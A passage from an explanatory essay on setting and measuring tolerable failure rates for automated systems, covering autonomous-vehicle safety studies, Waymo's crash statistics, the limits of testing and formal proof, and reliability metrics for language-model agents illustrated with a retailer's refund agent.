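To make this comparison for the refund agent, the retailer needs to know how often its own staff get the task wrong, which many companies have never measured. It also needs to know how severe the errors are, because the agent can make fewer errors than the clerks and still lose more money. Suppose that in 10,000 refunds the clerks make 100 errors costing $5 each, and the agent makes 50 errors. If 49 of the agent's errors cost $5 each and the other pays a fraudster $20,000, the agent loses $20,245 while the clerks lose $500. The retailer should therefore compare the agent's and clerks'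 error rates separately for each level of severity.

Human performance is a sensible minimum, because a company needs a very good reason to replace people with something worse. But that minimum is little help in deciding how much better than people a machine should be.

### Whether waiting costs lives

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, argued in 2017 that demanding that automated cars perform much better than human drivers can lead to deaths. Their *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) describes a model that varies how widely automated cars spread, how much more people travel because of them, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade existing cars. They ran it on 500 possible futures.

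RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures for the United States:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to improve |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
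| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In every future they examined, early introduction saved more lives over the long term. In most, it also saved more in the near term.

The early cars save few of these lives directly. If cars that are 10% safer drive 5% of all miles, they prevent about 0.5% of road deaths, or fewer than 200 of the 37,000 in the United States in 2016. Most of the gain comes later, because an early start allows more years for the cars to spread and more miles of driving from which to improve them. In the early case, the cars become 90% safer in 2035, five years before any go on sale in the late case.

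The argument therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve. If they stay only 10% safer, or if owners cannot upgrade the cars they have, much of the benefit disappears. Sifakis objects to monthly changes in critical software, but if nobody may change a car after certification, its mistakes can't be used to improve it. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. She thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the research.

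Sifakis takes nearly the opposite view. In his 2026 article, he calls the argument that AI systems are "good enough" for some applications a "dangerous lure". He writes that the unsolved problems should lead to more research rather than lead engineers to lower their standards. He would keep a system out of settings where trust is essential if nobody can establish that it has the properties trust requires.

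Sifakis's own standard for critical systems, about one failure in a hundred million hours, is far stricter than what human drivers achieve. Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles in 2016. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that year's 37,000 deaths amount to one per 2.9 million hours or so. Even if every failure of an automated car killed someone, a car that met his standard would cause about 97% fewer deaths. For cars, his requirement is close to the near-perfect policy whose toll in lives Kalra and Groves calculated, and he doesn't count the deaths that happen while engineers try to meet it.

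But Sifakis has a good answer to RAND's model. The model takes a car's initial safety as an input, when in practice someone has to measure it, and RAND acknowledged that no accepted method existed for telling whether a particular car had reached a threshold. A manufacturer could believe that its car is 10% safer than human drivers when it is 20% more dangerous, and a 10% margin is too small to protect against that mistake.

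The case for early introduction is strongest when the present way of doing a task causes a lot of harm and the machine is better by a margin large enough to detect. Waymo's driverless taxis, which the company reports have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, are a better candidate than the barely improved car in Kalra and Groves's example. The retailer has much less reason to hurry, because clerks can keep handling refunds while it waits for a better agent, and the delay causes no deaths.

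### How much more people demand of machines

Several surveys have measured how much safer than people a machine has to be before the public accepts it. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China, asking one group about human-driven cars and another about self-driving ones. Participants judged whether they could accept various levels of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for the same share of each group to accept them.

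In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found similar ratios. For deaths, self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. For property damage alone, the ratio was 3.5 in both countries.

The absolute numbers are much harder to take seriously than the ratios, because regulators who treated them as binding would have to ban ordinary cars too. Half of the Chinese participants would accept about 2 deaths a year per million people from human-driven cars, but the estimated real figure in China was 188, about 90 times as high.

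In two further experiments in the later study, 292 Chinese and 273 South Korean students were told that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver. They still found its risks less acceptable than a human driver's. Their lower trust in the car statistically accounted for this difference, but their stronger fear of it did not. When 120 young South Koreans considered a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver, they rated the acceptability of its risk at 4.61 out of 10, almost the same as the 4.62 for a human-driven taxi. This fits the four- to fivefold ratio, though the group was small and young.

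In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 Americans in total, registering their predictions beforehand. In the first, 873 people said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer, the level at which cars go on sale in Kalra and Groves's early scenario.

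That result was not specific to machines. Another 872 people answered the same question about a human taxi driver, and they were no more willing to ride with one who was only 10% safer than average. A preference for human drivers appeared clearly only at higher levels of safety. Participants' high opinion of their own driving partly explains the result. The median participant believed that if everyone drove as they did, 66% of accidents would disappear. Those who rated their own driving higher also wanted the car to be safer.

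In the second study, 896 people rated themselves by percentile rank instead, because the scale in the first did not let anyone say they were worse than average. The median participant claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans. In the third study, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered those participants' rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but there was no significant effect on what they demanded from self-driving cars. On average, participants in this study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

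Shariff and colleagues also point to betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect. They cite an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One failed in 2% of cases. The other failed in 1%, but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, although it left them at greater risk overall. They may react the same way when a self-driving car advertised as a safety device kills someone.

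Studies in medicine find a similar demand. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* describes a survey sent in spring 2025 to 1,000 randomly chosen people in Sweden, half of them physicians. The survey asked how many cases an AI system could acceptably miss compared with current care. For chest pain, many members of the public wanted no missed cases, while physicians accepted a few. The physicians' answer is easier to put into practice, because a system that never missed a heart attack would have to send many healthy people for tests. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the figures may not represent everyone.

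People seem to demand less extra reliability from machines when less is at stake. After a program that assesses knee arthritis misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, the team wondered what error rate was acceptable. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that radiology staff accepted errors in 6.8% of cases from AI and 11.3% from people, a ratio of about 1.7. This result and the lower ratio for property damage in the driving surveys weakly support Sifakis's view that people are especially strict with machines when an error would be severe.

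*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) observes that research on self-driving cars asks people how risky they find the cars far more often than how risky they find the drivers around them. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. People who mainly suffer from others' bad driving may accept a higher failure rate from automated vehicles than people who are proud of their own driving.

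### Whether that demand should bind designers

Public opinion limits what a company can sell. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a British survey in which 36.8% of respondents said they would use a self-driving car that was as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 56.5% for a car that was slightly safer, and to about three in four for one that was much safer. A car that only just reaches the level of safety in the Automated Vehicles Act might therefore be legal but attract few passengers.

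Whether designers also have a duty to meet the public's figure depends on the reasons behind it. Some are good reasons for wanting a machine to be several times as safe as a person:

- The estimate of its failure rate may be wrong, especially if it is new.
- Thousands of copies can repeat the same error before anyone stops them.
- It can't be held accountable as a driver or a clerk can.

The finding about trust fits this interpretation. Participants who heard that a self-driving car was as safe as a human driver may have doubted it, and outside an experiment that doubt would often be justified.

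Other reasons for demanding a lower failure rate shouldn't bind designers. A passenger's mistaken belief that they drive better than three-quarters of the population is no reason to keep a safer car from someone else. Betrayal aversion is a real feeling, but a regulator who acted on it would choose the vaccine that leaves more people ill. Designers also can't treat survey answers as a literal requirement for future traffic when those answers imply that today's traffic is 90 times too dangerous.

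In a later study, Liu and colleagues propose three regions of risk. A self-driving car that is no safer than human drivers is unacceptable. One that is four to five times as safe may mark the boundary of what is tolerable, and one that is dozens to hundreds of times as safe is broadly acceptable. They do not intend regulators to apply this scheme directly. They accept Kalra and Groves's point that a strict threshold could lead to more deaths, and they describe the acceptable level of risk as a political matter.

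A ratio of four or five is a reasonable starting point for severe harm to people who have no choice about the risk, such as pedestrians. Designers should be willing to lower it as evidence accumulates, because most good reasons for a margin are about uncertainty. For passengers, who can refuse to get in, honest figures matter more than a high threshold. For $50 refund errors, the system hardly needs to be more reliable than the retailer's clerks, provided the retailer corrects mistakes promptly and customers can reach a person.

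The retailer should write down its chosen rates before it tests the agent. A team that has spent months on a project and finds an error rate of 1 in 2,000 will easily persuade itself that 1 in 2,000 is tolerable.

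## Estimating the failure rate from tests, operation and proof

The retailer will tolerate a wrong refund in 2 tasks out of 10,000 and a deleted customer database in 2 out of 100 million. It now has to find out whether its agent stays within those limits. Suppose the team gives the agent 1,000 refunds and it makes no mistakes. An agent that gets 2 refunds in 1,000 wrong, ten times the limit, would still get through this test without a mistake about 14% of the time.

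### The 3/p rule

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial (which can be a task, an hour or a mile), the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p*, this is very close to e^(−*pn*). By convention, the team rules out a failure rate if the chance of a clean run at that rate is below 5%. The chance falls to 5% when *pn* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After about 3/*p* trials without a failure, the team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*.

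| Claim | Failure-free trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 wrong refunds in 10,000 tasks | 15,000 tasks | 8 weeks at 100,000 tasks a year |
| Fewer than 2 deleted databases in 100 million tasks | 150 million tasks | 1,500 years at 100,000 tasks a year |
| Less than 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years for one aircraft |

To be likely to pass such a test, an agent has to be much better than the limit. One right at the limit, with 2 wrong refunds in 10,000, would make three in 15,000 on average and pass only 5% of the time. An agent ten times as reliable would pass 74% of the time. A longer test can allow a few errors. The team can make the same claim after about 24,000 tasks with one error, or 31,500 with two. But it has to fix the length and the permitted number of errors beforehand. If it extends the test whenever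 the result is disappointing, a bad agent gets several chances to pass.

The rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, that the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next, and that somebody notices every failure. Refund requests written by the developers are a poor sample because developers don't write the way angry customers do. If the clerk who checks the results misses half the errors, the agent appears to fail half as often as it does.

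### Why testing can't establish the lowest rates

Testing many units at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the previous section would fly 90 million hours in 30 years. If none had a catastrophic failure, the 3/*p* rule would support a claim that the rate is below one failure per 30 million hours. That is still more than 30 times the aviation limit, and passengers would have been exposed to the risk throughout the test.

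Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) showed that a record without failures gives only limited assurance about future reliability. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours. A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 10,000, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the next billion.

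Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and they also ruled out two apparent shortcuts. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix errors and extend the curve, but reaching one failure in a billion hours means extending it far beyond any observed rate. The second is to run several separately written versions of a program and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that they almost never fail together takes about as long as testing a single program to the same rate.

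The 3/*p* rule ignores whatever the team knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge as a prior probability, which the test results then raise or lower. Suppose engineers have designed a brake controller carefully and are 90% sure that it contains no serious mistake. They then run it for 50,000 hours without a failure:

- If the mistake they fear would cause a failure every 10,000 hours on average, the probability that it is there drops from 10% to less than 0.1%.
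- If it would cause a failure every 10 million hours, the probability stays at about 10%, because the controller would almost certainly have passed the test anyway.

The test is very good at exposing a bad controller, but it can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one. If the engineers finish the test believing that the controller fails once in a billion hours, that belief comes almost entirely from their prior. Evidence for a prior can include the record of similar products, a disciplined development process or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify so strong a belief. Engineers should still collect it, but describe the result as a judgement about the design rather than a measured failure rate.

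### What Waymo's miles show

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to cars in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. Doing so without a death would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. To show that they were 20% less deadly, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Reported injuries are far more frequent than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

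Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they put cars on the market. Waymo has since collected nearly 275 million miles, most of them while running a taxi service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. In absolute numbers, the cars had about 183 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The main types were:

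| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its taxis use, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate, since an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own.

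That last correction is the easiest to dispute because it applies a national estimate to particular cities, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, but the reduction is far larger than the 31% needed to match unimpaired drivers in the previous section's example. The cars' age doesn't explain the result either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

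Waymo has an interest in these figures, but it publishes the data behind them, and outsiders have reached the same general conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a US road safety institute funded by insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The institute counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police, with or without injuries, so its percentage is not directly comparable with Waymo's. It also called for better federal monitoring of automated vehicles.

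Both sides of Waymo's comparison include every crash, whoever caused it. Waymo doesn't publish its own judgements about fault because it considers fault a legal question. The newsletter Understanding AI has tried to work out fault from crash reports. Its review *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covers 45 crashes up to August 2025, three of which happened because a passenger opened a door into someone's path, usually a cyclist's. Another review, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, lists 12 cases in which someone ran into a moving Waymo and four in which the fault was mixed or unclear. In one of those four, a teenager got out of a Waymo travelling at 35 miles an hour.

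### What the record can't yet show about deaths

Press reports describe at least two fatal crashes during Waymo's 271 million miles, but nothing in these reports suggests that Waymo caused either death. NBC Bay Area reported that one was a multi-car collision in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a Waymo was rear-ended. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to a company spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), an empty Waymo was turning right and had yielded to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Another vehicle hit the motorcyclist less than a second later and drove off. Brad Templeton, a columnist and former Waymo adviser, wrote that Waymo was "apparently not at fault".

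Two fatal crashes are too few to estimate a rate. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars could be far less deadly than human drivers or twice as deadly. This comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths. Even with no further fatal crashes, it would need well over 500 million miles in total, about twice what it has now, to rule out a rate as high as the national average.

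Kalra and Paddock's fatality rate for human drivers includes deaths in which somebody else hit a careful driver. If both crashes are left out of Waymo's record because Waymo didn't cause them, a fair comparison would have to leave out those deaths too. The record would then contain no fatal failures and would almost reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but matching the lower human rate would require more miles than that.

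Serious injuries provide better evidence. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, about 3 instead of 58. Most of the factors that make a crash cause serious injuries also make it more likely to kill, so Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths as well. This inference would fail if the cars had a rare defect that nearly always killed someone, such as not recognising a certain kind of truck at high speed.

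The results also apply only to conditions like those in which Waymo collected them. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. The cars ran many software releases over those miles, so the results are weaker evidence about the latest one.

The evidence on injuries is strong for city streets like these, but it is far too little to show that Waymo's cars meet Sifakis's standard for critical systems, about one failure in 100 million hours. Showing that would take 300 million hours without a failure. At 30 miles an hour, that is 9 billion miles, or 33 times what Waymo has driven.

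### Sifakis's objections to counting miles

Sifakis objects to mileage itself as a measure of safety, especially in simulation. Sifakis and Harel complain that the industry treats a low risk per simulated mile as almost a guarantee of safety, although "not all simulated miles are equally effective". A developer can add a million miles overnight by simulating an empty highway, and nobody has explained how many simulated miles are worth one real mile.

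Miles driven on real roads can be uninformative too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, consider a car that joins a main road without adjusting to the traffic. Suppose it travels at the same speed as a car on the main road, and the two collide if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. They will collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. In light traffic the car will usually merge without a collision, and each merge will count as a success. Li and colleagues conclude that the number of conflicts a car has encountered and how each one ended matter more than the distance it has driven.

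This is a good argument against citing mileage alone, but a much weaker one against Waymo's comparison with human drivers, who also drive plenty of easy miles on the same streets. A car that merged without adjusting to traffic would soon have more crashes than they do. Ordinary driving is the right sample for estimating the average injury rate on those streets, but a poor way to discover what the car does in situations too rare to have come up.

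Sifakis also objects that testers can't measure how much of an open environment they have covered. With conventional software, they can at least measure how much of the program they have run. If a refund program contains the instruction "if the order is over 50 euros, send it to a clerk", the tester needs at least one order above 50 euros and one at or below it, and a tool can list every such branch. Sifakis argues that activating every part of a neural network isn't equivalent to running every branch, because nobody knows how the network's internal activity relates to dangerous situations on the road. *AI* (Sifakis, 2023), the slides from a talk in Vienna, adds that under any proposed measure, two different sets of tests with the same coverage should give about the same score.

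Relying on coverage also means assuming that a system that handles a situation once will handle it again. Li and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when they tested eight openly available autopilots in simulators. In one test, the autopilot supplied with the Carla simulator approached an intersection at 5 metres per second, accelerated, reaching 6.3 metres per second after 2.7 metres, and passed safely through the gap in front of another car. The researchers then started a new test from that position and speed, with the other car where it had been at that moment. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently and the cars collided. For seven of the eight autopilots, a safe stop from one speed did not guarantee a safe stop from the lower speeds that the car passed through while braking.

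Sifakis's remaining objection is to the common shortcut of testing the worst case and assuming that easier ones are safe. Li and colleagues checked this assumption by widening the gaps between cars after an autopilot had managed a smaller gap. All four autopilots that relied on networks trained end to end had collisions or broke safety rules in some easier cases after passing harder ones. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the affected scenario types. Of the other four, which were built from separate modules, only Apollo had the same problem, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

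These percentages don't estimate how often a commercial car fails, because they come from open research systems in simulators, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult moments. They do show that a system can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. A developer who relies on worst-case tests therefore has to show that its own system, if it passes them, will also pass easier ones.

### Scenario tests and safety cases

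Defenders of scenario-based testing accept that some miles are more informative than others, so they test the dangerous moments directly. Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of a car once in every 100,000 miles, and a developer wants to show that this leads to a serious crash less than once in 100 million miles. Showing this through ordinary driving would take 300 million miles. The developer can instead simulate 3,000 varied red-light cases. If the car handles all of them, its chance of failing one is below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying this by the 1 in 100,000 chance per mile of meeting such a case gives 1 in 100 million.

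This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but the result is reliable only if the developer knows how often people really run red lights, the simulated sensors and cars behave like real ones, and the 3,000 cases vary as real ones do. The simulation can't establish any of these conditions. Given the findings of Li and colleagues, the sample also has to include easy cases as well as hard ones. The developer has to repeat the calculation for each kind of dangerous situation, and it leaves out any that nobody listed.

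Developers who choose difficult scenarios can also make them too difficult. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* by calculating from a car's braking and acceleration whether it has any safe option. If it has none, testers learn nothing about the autopilot from a crash. In one test where the car did have a safe option, the Apollo autopilot waited at a junction and then pulled out just as another car reached the merge point, hitting it in the side. Such situations depend on precise distances and speeds, so random simulation would rarely produce them.

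In their later paper, Li and colleagues also say that an autopilot has not failed if another vehicle unexpectedly runs a stop sign and causes an accident. That is reasonable when assigning blame, but an estimate of how many people will be hurt has to include other drivers' offences. A good driver avoids many of the crashes those offences could cause. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, which suggests that a machine can avoid many of them too.

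Waymo also replies that it uses more than mileage to decide whether a car is ready. It writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company divides possible hazards into groups, sets a criterion for each, and checks the evidence before releasing the software. The evidence includes simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. After release, the crash record serves as a check on the safety case.

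Much as in the Bayesian method, the safety case justifies a prior, and operation then tests it. A safety case also states its assumptions, so critics can challenge a particular one. But the developer writes the case and has reasons to want it accepted. Waymo says its approach includes independent analysis of its process. Outside reviewers also lack rules to check against. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most existing standards covered autonomy and uncertainty little or not at all.

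### What a formal proof establishes

Testing checks a program only on the inputs somebody tries, while formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of the program has a stated property for every permitted input. For example, a tester might try a refund program with a thousand different amounts, but a proof that it never refunds more than the customer paid covers every amount. A program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

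Proofs of this kind have long taken too much work for most software. Engineers spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. A language model can reduce this work by writing the proofs. Suppose a company asks one to prove that no input up to a set size can make a program crash with a memory error. If a bug makes this false, somebody has to patch it before any proof can succeed.

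The language model doesn't have to be highly reliable to do this work. If it writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects the proof and some computing time is wasted, so an error in the proof has low criticality. An error in the statement being proved is more serious, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong property. A person still has to read the statement and decide whether it describes the property that matters.

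A proof can replace the 3/*p* trials for the property it covers, but its assumptions may not hold in use. The company's proof about memory errors wouldn't cover larger inputs or errors unrelated to memory. A faulty chip could also behave differently from the mathematical model. These gaps are usually easier to examine than an unknown failure rate, because the assumptions are written down.

Neural networks run on conventional code, and engineers can prove that this code multiplies numbers correctly and doesn't crash. Both proofs could hold for an autopilot that mistakes the moon for a traffic light, because the error lies in what the network has learned, which is stored in millions or billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Sifakis acknowledges that researchers can prove some limited properties of networks, such as that no small change to the pixels of one particular picture will alter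 how the network classifies it. But that proof doesn't cover other pictures or establish that the original classification was right.

A larger obstacle is that tasks such as telling a dog from a cat have no formal requirement, and better proof-writing tools can't supply one. Sifakis distinguishes systems whose correct output can be defined mathematically, such as a chess program, from those whose output a person has to interpret, such as a language model. He puts self-driving cars in the first group, though they still depend on recognising pedestrians, which has no such definition.

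The retailer could have its payment code formally verified to prove that it never refunds more than the customer paid or pays for the same order twice. If every payment went through that code, these guarantees would hold even if the agent badly misread a complaint. But a proof about the code cannot show whether a customer who reports a missing parcel is telling the truth. The retailer has to check a sample of the agent's decisions to find out how often it misjudges such claims.

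## Measuring the reliability of agents built on language models

Published tests of software agents usually report only the share of tasks the agent completed. Suppose two refund agents each handle 90% of requests correctly. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on any request. Agent B always fails on orders paid in a foreign currency, which make up a tenth of requests, and always succeeds on the rest.

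If the retailer gives Agent A the same request five times, and the runs are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%. For ten runs it is 35%. Agent B succeeds all ten times on 90% of requests and never on the others. The retailer can make Agent B nearly faultless by giving foreign orders to a clerk. No such rule helps with Agent A, because it may get any request wrong. A trial that uses each request only once would not reveal the difference, since both agents have a 59% chance of handling five different requests without a mistake.

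Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while pass^k requires all of them to succeed. With five runs, Agent A scores 99.999% on pass@k and 59% on pass^k. The higher figure is relevant to a programmer who asks for five versions of a function and keeps one that works, but not to the retailer, which can't choose among several attempts at the same refund.

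### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took these dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

An agent is consistent if it does the same thing each time it repeats a task. To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times and record the share of successful runs, *p*. The score for the task is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. Agent B therefore scores 1 and Agent A scores 0.64. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the success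 rate.

An erratic agent looks more consistent than it is when it is tested on only a few runs. If an agent succeeds at random half the time, its true consistency score is 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. Its measured score over five runs will average 0.2.

The other consistency metrics compare, across repeated runs, the actions an agent takes, their sequence, and the time and money it uses. An agent may pay the right refund every time, but its records will be harder to audit if it sometimes checks the purchase before the customer's history and sometimes afterwards.

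Robustness is the agent's success rate under a disturbance divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 72% when the payment system keeps timing out scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness separately for faults in the agent's tools, changes in data formats, and reworded instructions with the same meaning.

Predictability depends on how confident the agent says it is in each result. There are two main ways to assess this:

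- **Calibration** compares stated confidence with actual success. Testers sort the tasks into groups by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups.
- **Discrimination** is the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success. Suppose it was 95%, 90% and 70% confident in three correct refunds, and 80% and 60% confident in two wrong ones. It ranked five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.83.

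An agent can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If Agent A gets 90% of refunds right and reports 90% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to choose which refunds to check. Another agent with the same success rate might report 65% confidence whenever it is right and 45% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration score is only 0.64, but its discrimination is perfect, so the retailer could use its confidence to decide which cases to refer to a clerk.

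Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score on the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. They square the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), average the squares and subtract the result from 1.

### Scoring frequency and severity together

The safety dimension has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a set of rules, such as a rule to verify a customer's identity. The harm metric is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it does break one, where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. If a task involves several violations, only the worst counts. The safety score is:

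1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those tasks)

Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, always at low severity (weighted 0.25), and another does so in 2.5% of tasks, always at high severity (weighted 1.0). Both score 0.975, because the violation rate times the weight is 0.025 for each. Over the retailer's 100,000 tasks a year, the first agent would commit 10,000 minor violations and the second 2,500 severe ones. If a minor violation is a $50 refund error and a severe one is a deleted database costing $500,000, the annual losses would be $500,000 for the first agent and $1.25 billion for the second.

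The scores are equal because the formula treats a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. Aviation's limits imply a factor of about a hundred between neighbouring severity classes. The retailer could replace the three weights with its own costs, but the result would still be an expected loss, which is a weak measure when one error can ruin the business.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of three dimensions and leave out the fourth, safety, because they say an average hides severe violations, which are rare. For example, an agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99. Including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. They instead treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

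This reasoning also counts against the safety score, since it too averages over tasks. The number of violations at each level of severity is more useful to someone who has set a separate tolerable rate for each kind of harm. Rabanser and colleagues report these numbers for one of their benchmarks.

### What fifteen models' results show

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and cancellations. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the 26 verified ones.

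Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero where they could. They also tried five rewordings of each task, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Afterwards they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The separate measures differed a great deal:

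| Measure | Result in newer models |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness to faults and format changes | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | Modestly better, but many models remain sensitive |
| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Compliance with rules | Clearly better |

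Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a large model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Running the agents at zero temperature probably made them look more consistent than they would be in practice, because developers often need a higher temperature to get the best success rate.

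Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model tested, including the newest. This is the most relevant finding for the retailer. Most violations were of low or moderate severity.

The faulty τ-bench tasks are also a warning to anyone writing their own test. The researchers found that nearly every agent looked more predictable on the verified tasks than on the full set, especially in calibration. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct appear overconfident. The retailer should have two clerks agree on the right refund before it marks the agent's answer wrong.

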